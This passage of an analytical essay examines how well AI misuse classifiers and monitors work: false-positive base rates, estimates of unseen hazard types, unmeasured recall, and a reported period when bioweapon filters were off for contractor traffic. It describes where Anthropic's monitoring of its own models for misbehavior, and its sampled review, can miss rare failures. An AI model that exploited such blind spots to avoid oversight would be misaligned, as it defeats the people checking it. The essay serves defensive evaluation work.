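At a false-positive rate of 3.7%, the classifier would raise almost 3,900 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. To show that about half of its flags would be correct, testers would have to run it on 300,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm. The whole nuclear test contained only about a thousandth as many prompts.

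The top row is a worst case. The 3.7% is the highest rate consistent with the test results, not the most likely one. It also comes from prompts about nuclear subjects, while most people talk to Claude about other subjects, such as cooking, that are much less likely to set off a nuclear classifier.

Suppose instead that one conversation in 1,000 concerns nuclear subjects, and that a reliable topic filter passes only those 10,000 conversations, including all 100 harmful ones, to the classifier. At the same 3.7% false positive rate, the classifier would raise 366 false alarms, and 21% of its flags would be right. The filter reduces false alarms as much as cutting the false positive rate by a factor of about 1,000 would, which is a good argument for designs like OpenAI's two-stage filter for biology.

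A later stage can also remove false alarms, but it may discard real cases with them. Anthropic uses two stages to monitor its own models for misbehavior during internal use, a different task with a similar base-rate problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, notes that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but also discarded most of the true positives in two of the evaluations.

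How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag sends a conversation to a reviewer, 1,000 false alarms in ten million conversations may be acceptable for the sake of finding 95 dangerous ones. If a flag blocks the answer, each false alarm stops legitimate work, mostly by scientists and students in that field.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A grid contains only the hazards that someone thought of, so it would be useful to know how much is missing. Good–Turing estimation, named after the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing, gives an answer under the right conditions. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

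chance of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once.

Suppose reviewers collect 200 harmful requests at random and sort them into 30 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. They can then estimate that about 12 / 200, or 6%, of future harmful requests will be of a kind they haven't seen.

This works because each of the 200 requests can stand in for the next one to arrive. If we remove a request, its kind is missing from the remaining 199 only when no other request is of that kind. That is true of 12 of the 200, so 6% is a reasonable forecast of the chance that the next request will be of a new kind.

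The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing or how serious they are. The 6% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers distinguish between kinds. If they treated every unusual detail as a new kind, many more kinds would appear only once and the estimate would rise.

A larger problem is that the formula only works if the requests come from the same source as future ones, and test prompts don't. *BELLS-O* has 100 harmful prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, a number its designers chose. Because of that choice, no kind appears exactly once, and the formula gives zero, as though no other kind of harm existed.

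Red-team results are no better for this purpose, because testers don't choose topics as ordinary users do. The estimate rises with the number of one-off findings, so it will be higher when testers get credit for novelty and lower when they build on each other's successes. Real attackers may also change what they ask for when a filter blocks them, so a sample of their past requests could be a poor guide to future ones.

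Flagged traffic has a different flaw. It contains no examples of the kinds of harm that the classifier never recognizes. The formula would then estimate how many new kinds the classifier will go on to flag, but the question is about the kinds it will miss.

The method could work on a random sample of all traffic, labeled by people who can recognize specialist hazards. But if one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, they would need to read about 20 million conversations to collect 200 harmful ones.

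### Misses that nobody counts

After release, a company can measure precision by having people check what the classifier flagged. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the harmful conversations the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 harmful conversations among the flags from ten million. Recall is 80% if the classifier missed 20 others but only 10% if it missed 720, and reviewers can't tell which is true from the flagged conversations alone.

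Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic can reveal missed harms, but it is very inefficient when those harms are rare. If 20 harmful conversations remain among ten million, a sample of 10,000 has only a 2% chance of containing even one. Finding none would therefore be very weak evidence that few were missed. By the 3/n rule, as many as 0.03% of the unflagged conversations, or 3,000, could still be harmful, and recall could be below 3%. To lower that bound to 100 conversations, reviewers would have to read 300,000 and find no harmful ones.

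Companies can review more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. This is worth doing, but it won't find a hazard that the classifier scores far below the threshold.

Another option is to run a second classifier and compare the results. Suppose one classifier finds 80 harmful conversations, another finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. If the two make their errors independently, the second classifier's 60 act as a sample of all the harmful conversations. The first caught 48 of those 60, so its recall is about 80%, and there are about 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 harmful conversations in total. But the errors probably aren't independent, since classifiers often learn from similar data and lack the same specialist knowledge. If there were another 40 harmful conversations that neither could recognize, the first classifier's recall would be 57%,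 and the comparison would still give 80%. In the medical study by Li and colleagues, for example, OpenAI's filter and one of the models behind it seemed to miss many of the same queries.

An advantage of random review is that nobody can predict what it will cover. Mowshowitz recommends that Anthropic use it to monitor its own models, so that every output has some chance of being inspected, however harmless it looks. Anthropic already samples about 0.02% of all its internal traffic, though not consistently. Sampling at that rate could reveal a widespread failure but would almost never find a rare one. If a classifier had 20 misses in ten million conversations, the sample would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them.

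Some projects also look harmful only when you read many requests together. A grid of single prompts can't cover them, and a reviewer who sees one conversation at a time may miss them too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes Anthropic's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Customers whose agreements now bar Anthropic from keeping their data would lose some privacy under this plan.

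### A classifier that wasn't running

The figures so far apply only to traffic that the classifier checks. The share of all harmful traffic that a safeguard catches is its detection rate multiplied by the share of harmful traffic it checks. The nuclear classifier, for example, monitors only a percentage of Claude traffic. If it checked 10% of harmful conversations and detected 94.8% of those, it would catch about 9.5% of all harmful conversations.

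Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much larger gap of this kind. The company pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons ran on none of this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have gotten a job with one of them.

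The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. Because the exchanges weren't logged, no one could review them.

The classifier did not run on those platforms, so even a perfect classifier would have missed every harmful exchange there, and no benchmark of the classifier would have revealed the gap. To find such a gap, a company has to send known test prompts through every product, vendor platform and type of account, then check that the system blocks them and records the block. This is much easier than covering every hazard, because a company can list its own systems.

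Anthropic went back through the retained transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which it had instructed to flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. This is reassuring, especially because the review covered the whole period rather than a sample. But the review relied on a classifier to find rare harms, and any it missed were not counted. Sonnet 5 read what people had written, so it could have missed dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. The red-teaming exercises offer a partial check. If Anthropic knows how many harmful conversations its red teamers held, it can calculate what share of them the review found, at least for the kinds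 of harm they were testing.

Anthropic also argues that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, so a few stray exchanges would matter little. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is riskier but thinks a single conversation could make a large difference to someone stuck on only one or two steps. If he is right, a search has to find isolated exchanges as well as long projects, and the low number of flags is less reassuring.

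He and Anthropic both worry mainly that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. The same report includes at least one other. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling vendors gained unauthorized access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, reviewed the logs, and judged the risk to be low.

### Research that the classifier let through

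A company can also look for misses by starting with its models' users instead of the classifier's flags. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology research that could support weapons development. All five involved people using Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

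The classifier's part in these cases varied widely.

| Cases | What the classifier did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Blocked the original requests, which led to an investigation | Later, editorial help with related research |
| One | Kept the work off Anthropic's stronger models | Mostly clerical help from its weakest models |
| Three | Blocked little or nothing | Ranged from drafting a grant application to computational research |

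In the case that began with a block, the classifier had stopped all of the original requests. Anthropic investigated anyway, because the content and the institution behind it were worrying, and discovered a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. A block can therefore provide a useful lead even when it has prevented the immediate harm. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

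Anthropic chose the table's five cases as illustrations, not as a random sample, so they don't show that the classifier misses 60% of concerning biology. The classifier also worked as intended in at least two of the three cases it let through. Its designers built it to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and those cases involved expert research on other subjects. A coverage test based on the classifier's own policy would have counted those results as correct.

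It's also unclear what the correct label would have been, since a dual-use request may not reveal its purpose. Sometimes the scientist doesn't know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science. Expert labeling would not enable a classifier to detect a purpose that the person making the request doesn't know.

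Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both permit the beneficial research and prevent the harmful research in these areas, and that the company should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. This is a reasonable response to the ambiguity, but the difficulty then becomes deciding whom to trust. Several of these scientists worked at credible institutions and might have passed a check of credentials alone.

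The threat report briefly mentions a search that may be the most useful one for measuring coverage. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Because the search started with the institutions, it could find work that the classifier had never flagged. If Anthropic had experts label all of these efforts and published how many of the concerning ones the classifier caught, outsiders would have a rare estimate of recall on real requests. The estimate would be rough because it would rest on a few cases, and it would leave out anyone Anthropic couldn't already connect to an institution, such as someone working alone.
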